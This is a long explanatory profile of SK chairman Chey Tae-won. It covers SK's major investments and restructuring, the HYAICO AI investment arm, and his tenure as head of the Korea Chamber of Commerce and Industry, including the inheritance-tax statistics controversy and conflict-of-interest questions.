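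For several years the investment looked poor, and SK hynix wrote down its value, but it now looks excellent. Half of the dividend for the third quarter of 2026 is a special payment to share the gains from Kioxia. That half is about 7 trillion won, more than SK hynix invested. In the second quarter, SK hynix's net profit of 93.8 trillion won exceeded its revenue of 79.3 trillion, which is possible only with huge gains outside its own operations, probably from Kioxia. Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand* reports that net profit fell 58% in the third quarter while operating profit rose, so some of these gains may since have reversed.

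The purchase of LG Siltron, also in 2017, was smaller and caused more trouble. Siltron makes wafers, the silicon discs on which companies such as SK hynix build their chips. SK Inc. bought 51% from LG for about 620 billion won, and regulators including the Competition Commission of Singapore (2017) cleared the deal. SK Inc. then raised its stake to 70.6%. Chey personally took the remaining 29.4% through a swap, in which brokers bought the shares and any gain or loss went to him.

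The Fair Trade Commission objected to Chey taking a stake in Siltron. The later shares cost about 30% less each than those in the first 51%, and the commission argued that SK Inc. had given up a profitable opportunity so that its controlling shareholder could have it. In December 2021 it fined Chey and SK Inc. 800 million won each. The Seoul High Court cancelled the fines in January 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in June 2025, holding that a company does not hand over a business opportunity merely by declining to buy a minority stake. SK Inc. already had more than two thirds of Siltron, enough to pass any shareholder resolution, so it had little need for the rest.

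Chey won the case, but the arrangement still looks bad because he bought shares that a company under his influence had declined. Siltron has been an unremarkable investment. Its operating profit fell 32.7% in the last quarter of 2025 because customers were using up their wafer inventories, according to *자사주 소각에 따른 재무적 효과 결국 주가에 반영 전망* (2026), a broker's note on SK Inc. By then, SK Inc. had put its stake up for sale.

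The largest of the three deals came in October 2020, when SK hynix agreed to pay $9 billion for Intel's NAND business. It wanted Intel's data-centre drives because it had little presence in that market. Investors were unconvinced, and Song's *Stock Prices Fall... Foreigners Sell Off in Large Volume* describes heavy selling by foreigners, although the share price fell by less than 2% that day. SK hynix named the business Solidigm. It lost trillions of won in the memory slump of 2022 and 2023, then recovered because of demand from AI data centres. The sceptics were right about the price for the first few years, but SK hynix could afford to wait because it had income from DRAM.

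### Batteries, hydrogen and the "rebalancing"

SK's battery maker, SK On, was less fortunate in its market. Chey's group built it up from within SK Innovation and spent heavily on factories, including a joint venture with Ford in the United States, expecting sales of electric cars to keep growing fast. Sales grew more slowly than planned, and the factories ran below capacity. SK On had an operating loss of about 1.1 trillion won in 2024, and its loss widened again in the last quarter of 2025, according to the broker's note on SK Inc. Ford and SK On agreed in December 2025 to end the venture and divide the plants.

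A smaller investment in hydrogen did worse. In early 2021 SK Inc. and its gas affiliate SK E&S paid about $1.6 billion, or roughly $29 a share, for 9.9% of Plug Power, an American maker of hydrogen fuel cells. The share price more than doubled within weeks, and for a while the purchase looked like Chey's quickest success. By March 2025 the shares traded below $2, over 90% less than SK had paid, and shareholders complained about the group's failed investments at that month's annual meeting.

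By his own account, Chey was early to a growing industry with both Hynix and Plug Power, but the price he paid was reasonable only for Hynix. Hynix was a working company with factories, customers and advanced technology, and SK Telecom bought it near the bottom of a cycle, when there were no other bidders. Plug Power had never made an annual profit, and SK bought in when investors everywhere wanted hydrogen shares. This comparison rests on very few cases.

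Since 2024 SK has been selling and merging affiliates under the name "rebalancing". It sold its car-rental business for about 820 billion won and 85% of SK Specialty, which makes gases for chip factories, for about 2.6 trillion won. The sales reduce debt. In November 2024 SK Innovation also absorbed SK E&S, whose steady profits from gas and power could help cover the losses of SK Innovation's battery maker, SK On. The National Pension Service voted against the merger because it expected SK Innovation's shareholders to lose by it. It had raised the same kind of objection to the holding-company merger of 2015.

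Executives agreed at a seminar in November 2026 to continue the policy and to balance financial stability against new investment, according to *SK chairman calls for AI expansion beyond chips into models, services* (Ko, 2026).

### HYAICO

Much of the new investment will go through HYAICO, SK hynix's American AI investment company, which is to invest in American AI companies and in infrastructure such as data centres. SK hynix announced HYAICO in January 2026 under a provisional name and said on 3 November that Chey would chair its board. The chief executive is Song Hyun-jong, a president of SK hynix, and the other directors include Kwak and the head of SK Telecom.

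HYAICO is the old Solidigm company with a new name and purpose, though reports differ on how it relates to the former Intel business. Jo (2026), in *SK hynix puts Chey Tae-won at helm of $10b US AI investment*, writes that HYAICO will "operate through Solidigm", which suggests that Solidigm will do the investing. The Korea Times' *SK Group chairman to chair board of SK hynix's US AI arm* (2026) explains more clearly that SK hynix NAND Product Solutions, the legal company that took over Intel's business, becomes HYAICO, and that SK hynix is setting up a new subsidiary to carry on the Solidigm name. 권 (2026), in *최태원, SK하이닉스 美 AI 투자법인 이사회 의장 맡아*, also describes HYAICO as using Solidigm's corporate structure.

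This explains why two reports from June 2026 seem to describe different companies, though both are about SK hynix NAND Product Solutions. Ryu wrote in *SKTelecom Invests 7384억원 in SK hynix's NAND Business Subsidiary* that SK Telecom would pay 738.4 billion won for 0.9% of a firm specialising in AI investment. Four days later, Lee (2026) reported in *SKT Invests 397.1 Billion Won in SK hynix's U.S. NAND Subsidiary* that it would pay 397.1 billion won for 0.62% of a memory business. The price per share was nearly the same in both reports, about 617 million won, so the smaller purchase may be a first instalment of the larger one.

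The whole company is worth about 64 trillion won by Lee's figures, roughly six times what SK hynix agreed to pay Intel. That valuation may not be fully reliable, because one SK affiliate was buying from another and the total may include money meant for AI investments.

SK hynix has promised up to $10 billion, but it will pay only when HYAICO finds something to buy and asks for the money. It also plans to keep Solidigm's memory profits separate from the AI fund and return them to its own shareholders, though it has not explained how. The chairmanship gives Chey a formal say over this money that he lacks at SK hynix. The full $10 billion would be about six times the stake in Plug Power, but SK hynix could lose all of it and still have most of its cash.

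## Chairman of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry since 2021

The KCCI is the only large organisation that Chey leads without owning any part. Its members elected him in 2021 and again in 2024, and under its rules he must step down in March 2027.

### A chamber created by law

The KCCI is a private federation of 73 local chambers of commerce. It operates under the Chamber of Commerce and Industry Act of 1952, and the trade ministry supervises it. Its members range from small local firms to Samsung Electronics. The Elec, a trade publication, reported over 180,000 members when Chey was first nominated. *SK chief wins 2nd term as KCCI chair* (Park, 2024) put the number above 200,000, and Shanghai Forum later gave 190,000, so the differences probably come from counting and rounding.

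The chairman takes members' complaints to ministers and parliament, represents Korean business abroad and sets the priorities of the chamber's research staff. He cannot make rules or require members to adopt a position. A full-time vice-chairman runs the secretariat, and recent vice-chairmen have been former trade officials.

For decades governments listened mainly to the Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), a voluntary club of large companies founded in 1961, rather than to the chamber. Chey's father once chaired the FKI, as did the heads of Samsung, Hyundai and LG. In 2016 the press revealed that it had raised about 77 billion won from big companies for two foundations linked to Choi Soon-sil, a confidante of President Park Geun-hye. Samsung, Hyundai Motor, SK and LG left the federation, and the next government kept it at a distance. By February 2021 the FKI was struggling to find a new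 chairman, according to Kim's *Will Economic Organizations Facing Successive New Leaders Gain a Central Point*.

The other national associations each had a narrower focus, such as exports, labour relations or small business. That left the KCCI as the only one with both large and small members and good access to the government. Its position is less secure now because the four groups rejoined the FKI in 2023.

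### The election of 2021

The Seoul Chamber's leaders nominated Chey on 1 February 2021. The Elec reports that the vote was unanimous and included executives from Samsung, Hyundai Motor and LG. About 70 members of the Seoul Chamber elected him on 23 February. On 24 March the heads of the local chambers unanimously made him chairman of the KCCI, as Hwang reported in *Chairman Chey Tae-won*.

The March vote was close to a formality, because by custom the head of the Seoul Chamber also leads the KCCI. The custom probably exists because most large companies have their head offices in Seoul and the two organisations share a building and much of their staff. In effect, Seoul's companies choose the KCCI chairman and the other 72 chambers confirm the choice.

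Chey was the first head of one of South Korea's four largest business groups to hold the post. His two predecessors came from smaller chaebol, CJ and Doosan, while the biggest groups had worked through the Federation of Korean Industries. Parliament had also just passed three laws tightening the regulation of companies, despite opposition from business. The Asia Business Daily described hopes that Chey would get companies a better hearing. He became chairman despite two earlier criminal convictions, both followed by pardons.

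### Social value, and a website for proposals

Chey began by adding to the Seoul Chamber's vice-chairmen, who had come mostly from manufacturing and retail. At his suggestion, Kim Beom-su of the internet company Kakao and Kim Taek-jin of the game developer NCSoft joined them. Lee Hyung-hee, the head of SK's social value committee, also joined.

"Social value" is Chey's term for the good a company does for society, which he thinks firms should measure alongside profit. He had promoted the idea at SK for years before taking it to the chamber. *First Schedule as Chairman of the Federation... Choi Tae-won Expands His Reach* reports that the KCCI turned its corporate culture team into one for environmental, social and governance (ESG) management, and set up new teams for regional economies and tax policy. Chey admitted on the day of his election that he had goals but no specific method yet. Investors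 and regulators were already pushing large companies towards ESG reporting, so it is hard to say how much the chamber added.

The most visible result is a yearly festival that SK started in 2019 as a gathering of social enterprises. In 2024 it became a national event with the KCCI as a host. More than 400 organisations took part in September 2026, and the prime minister attended, according to iNews24's *최태원이 시작한 '사회적가치 실험'* (2026). Executives from at least five parts of SK also attended. An SK official said the group would keep taking part after Chey leaves the chamber, and that the participants could now organise the event themselves.

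The Korea Times' *SK Group chief reelected as head of biz lobby KCCI* names two other initiatives from Chey's first term: an online platform where the public can propose policies, and the Entrepreneurship Roundtable, a group of companies that promise to work on social problems. The Roundtable was still meeting in May 2026. The platform succeeds if the government adopts the proposals, but the article mentions no rule that changed because of it. Chey's predecessor, Park Yong-maan, left a more concrete result, the "sandbox", a scheme that lets companies try products that existing rules would block. In Hwang, Kim and Bu's *Economy Groups' 판 '확' Changes*, start-up founders said they wanted Chey to cut regulation as actively as Park had.

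### Busan and Gyeongju

The bid to hold the 2030 World Expo in Busan was the largest project of his first term, and it failed badly. Chey co-chaired the bid committee with the prime minister and spent much of 2023 travelling as a special envoy. On 28 November 2023 the member states of the Expo's governing body gave Riyadh 119 votes, Busan 29 and Rome 17.

South Korea had hoped to keep Riyadh below two thirds of the votes (110) and then win over Rome's supporters in a second round, but Riyadh won in the first. Even with all of Rome's votes, Busan would have had only 46. President Yoon Suk Yeol took responsibility. It would be unfair to put much of the blame on Chey, since the government led the bid and Saudi Arabia had started earlier. But Korean officials had been describing the race as close, so the people running the campaign, including Chey, seem to have misread it.

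Chey chaired the APEC CEO Summit, the business meeting held alongside the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, in Gyeongju from 28 to 31 October 2025. The KCCI counted a record 2,224 participants and a 22.8% rise in visitors to the city, according to Asia Economy's *Record Number of Participants Attend Gyeongju APEC CEO Summit* (2025).

These figures come from the organiser and measure attendance. Asia Economy's *Choi Tae-won Inspects Gyeongju APEC Business Event Site* (2025) reported a March forecast of 7.4 trillion won in economic effects, which attendance figures cannot confirm. The best evidence of a commercial result is an announcement by Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke on the last day. The company said it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 AI processors, including about 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor. The buyers may well have negotiated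 this separately, and the summit may just have been a convenient place to announce it.

In January 2026 the trade ministry began a special audit of spending on the event. An official on the organising committee had allegedly asked a hotel to invoice 48.5 million won for a booking that cost 45 million, according to The Star's *South Korea launches special audit over Apec summit spending* (2026). The allegation did not concern Chey.

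### The second term and the inheritance-tax dispute

The Seoul Chamber re-elected Chey on 29 February 2024. On 21 March all 80 people at the KCCI's general meeting voted for him, according to Asia Economy's *Choi Tae-won Confirmed for Reappointment as Chairman*. His promises were more modest this time. He said that even if he could not solve long-standing problems, it would be worth finding a direction that many people could agree on.

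After President Yoon briefly imposed martial law in December 2024, Chey wrote to chambers of commerce in 128 countries and the ambassadors of 116 countries, telling them that the Korean economy was stable, as Asia Economy's *Choi Tae-won* (2024) reports. Parliament impeached Yoon that month, the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung won the election in June. Lee's government worked with the chamber on the APEC summit and on tariff talks with the United States. They disagreed about company law. Lee's party wanted stronger rights for minority shareholders, which the business associations warned could lead to attacks on management.

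The open quarrel was about the chamber's own research. On 3 February 2026 the KCCI published a study proposing more ways to pay inheritance tax, which takes up to 50% of an estate, or 60% for some controlling shareholders. To show that the tax did harm, the press release cited an estimate from Henley & Partners, a British firm that advises wealthy people on emigration. By this estimate, South Korea's net loss of rich residents had doubled from 1,200 in 2024 to 2,400 in 2025, the fourth-highest in the world. When critics questioned the numbers, the chamber asked journalists that evening not to use them, according to Kim (2026) in *President Lee “That the KCCI would do such a thing”*.

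President Lee accused the chamber on 7 February of spreading "fake news" to pursue private interests. The KCCI apologised the same day. Two days later the trade minister announced an audit and said that the Henley material did not mention inheritance tax. Asia Economy's *Inheritance Tax Statistics "Fake News" Controversy Widens* reports that the tax service added that on average only 139 people a year with assets of at least 1 billion won reported emigrating.

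The government was right about the main point, because the chamber itself had added the link to inheritance tax. Henley & Partners told Hong (2026), in *Before Cracking Down on Business Lobby Groups*, that its figures indicate trends and cannot show how many people moved because of a particular policy. But the government's own number is a weaker rebuttal than it looks. People can live abroad for years without filing an emigration report, so the figures of 139 and 2,400 cover different groups. Hong also found that the chamber had cited the same statistics every year out of habit, which fits carelessness better than Lee's charge of deliberate fabrication.

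The opposition People Power Party accepted that the chamber had misquoted statistics, but argued that an audit and threats of punishment were a way of suppressing criticism. Financial News' *Lee calls inheritance tax claims ‘fake news’* (2026) reports that the party also accused Lee of double standards over his campaign promises on the tax.

Chey was in the United States at the time and reprimanded the secretariat. The chamber put Park Yangsoo, a former head of economic statistics at the Bank of Korea, in charge of checking facts, and promised reviews by outside experts. In a letter to staff on 12 February, Chey also suspended the chamber's own events and required all its executives to go through reappointment (Bae, 2026, *In the 'Fake News Controversy' of the Korea Chamber of Commerce*). This was a severe response to one press release, and probably aimed at the government as much as the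 staff. A week later, a KCCI official told Hong that the chamber was doing no separate work on fact-checking because the situation was so grave.

Relations had calmed by the summer. On 1 July Chey asked the speaker of the National Assembly for predictable rules on AI and semiconductors, and in mid-July the chamber held its annual forum on Jeju island as usual.

### Can the head of SK speak for everyone else?

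The KCCI's members include SK's competitors, its suppliers and thousands of firms with no connection to it. In February 2021, SK Innovation was in a legal dispute with LG Energy Solution in the United States over battery trade secrets. LG executives still backed Chey's nomination, nine days before the US trade commission ruled in LG's favour. Daum News' *Chey Tae-won named as incoming KCCI chief* reports that Chey refused to discuss the case after his election.

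LG's support suggests why large companies accept the arrangement. Ministers will see the head of SK at short notice, and much of what he asks for also helps his competitors. The tax credit for chip factories, which parliament raised for large companies from 15% to 20% in 2025, is worth a great deal to both SK hynix and Samsung. In July 2026 Chey called memory prices abnormally high and said they should fall, according to ETNews' *최태원 “메모리 가격 떨어져야…지금 가격은 비정상”* (2026). Many KCCI members buy memory chips, while SK hynix profits from the high price. But he made the remark at the chamber's Jeju forum and went on to discuss where new chip factories could go, so it was hard to tell whether he was speaking for the chamber or for SK.

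Other policies divide the members more sharply. SK hynix sits two levels below the holding company SK Inc., and the law requires a company in that position to own 100% of any Korean subsidiary, so it cannot share ownership of a new factory company with outside investors. In December 2025, after Chey had called for easier ways to finance AI investment, the government proposed lowering the requirement to 50%. Critics called this a favour to SK hynix. Samsung, SK's main competitor, has no holding company of this kind and would gain nothing. The economic case for the change may still be good, but the KCCI's chairman was asking for help with a problem that affected his own group.

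His personal interests are harder to separate from the chamber's work on company control. Business associations, including the KCCI, opposed making companies cancel their treasury shares, a rule that affects SK Inc. more than most. The inheritance-tax study is the most awkward example, because Chey's heirs would owe more than 3 trillion won on his SK Inc. shares at the 50% rate, and easier ways to pay would help them keep control. There is no evidence that he ordered the study, and every controlling family in the country has the same interest. But most KCCI members are not controlling families of conglomerates and might have chosen a different subject.

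Small firms have further reason for doubt. One start-up founder told Hwang and colleagues in 2021 that large companies were taking all the good recruits. Small suppliers also want higher prices from large customers, and SK is one of the largest. Small firms have their own association, the Korea Federation of SMEs, so they do not depend on Chey alone. His unanimous elections are weak evidence of their views, because he had no opponent.

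The KCCI made the problem worse in August 2026, when it nominated Kim Jeong-il as full-time vice-chairman, subject to a members' vote on 8 September. Kim spent most of his career at the trade ministry, which is normal for the post, but then worked for SK Square and ran external relations at SK hynix, as iNews24's *대한상의 신임 상근부회장에 김정일 前 산업부 전략실장 내정* (2026) reports. He is well qualified, and his knowledge of chips and trade policy would be useful to any chairman. But if he is appointed, the chamber's two most important officers will both come from SK, and a competitor with a complaint about SK will have nobody senior to take it to.

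The case for Chey is fairly strong on chip subsidies and trade, because his interests mostly match those of other large manufacturers, but it is weak on ownership rules and inheritance tax. The chamber could have dealt with much of this problem by letting someone else lead on those two subjects and by disclosing SK's interest in them in its publications.

### March 2027

A KCCI chairman serves a three-year term and can be reappointed once, so Chey cannot stand again. Park Yong-maan served for more than seven years only because he first finished the term of his predecessor, Sohn Kyung-shik. At the September 2026 festival, a reporter asked Chey how it felt to attend his last one as chairman, and he laughed and agreed that it was his last.

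No successor had been announced by early December 2026. If the chamber follows its custom, the Seoul Chamber will choose one early in 2027 and the local chambers will confirm the choice in March. Kim Jeong-il, the former SK executive who runs the secretariat, could remain after Chey leaves because his post is separate from the chairmanship.
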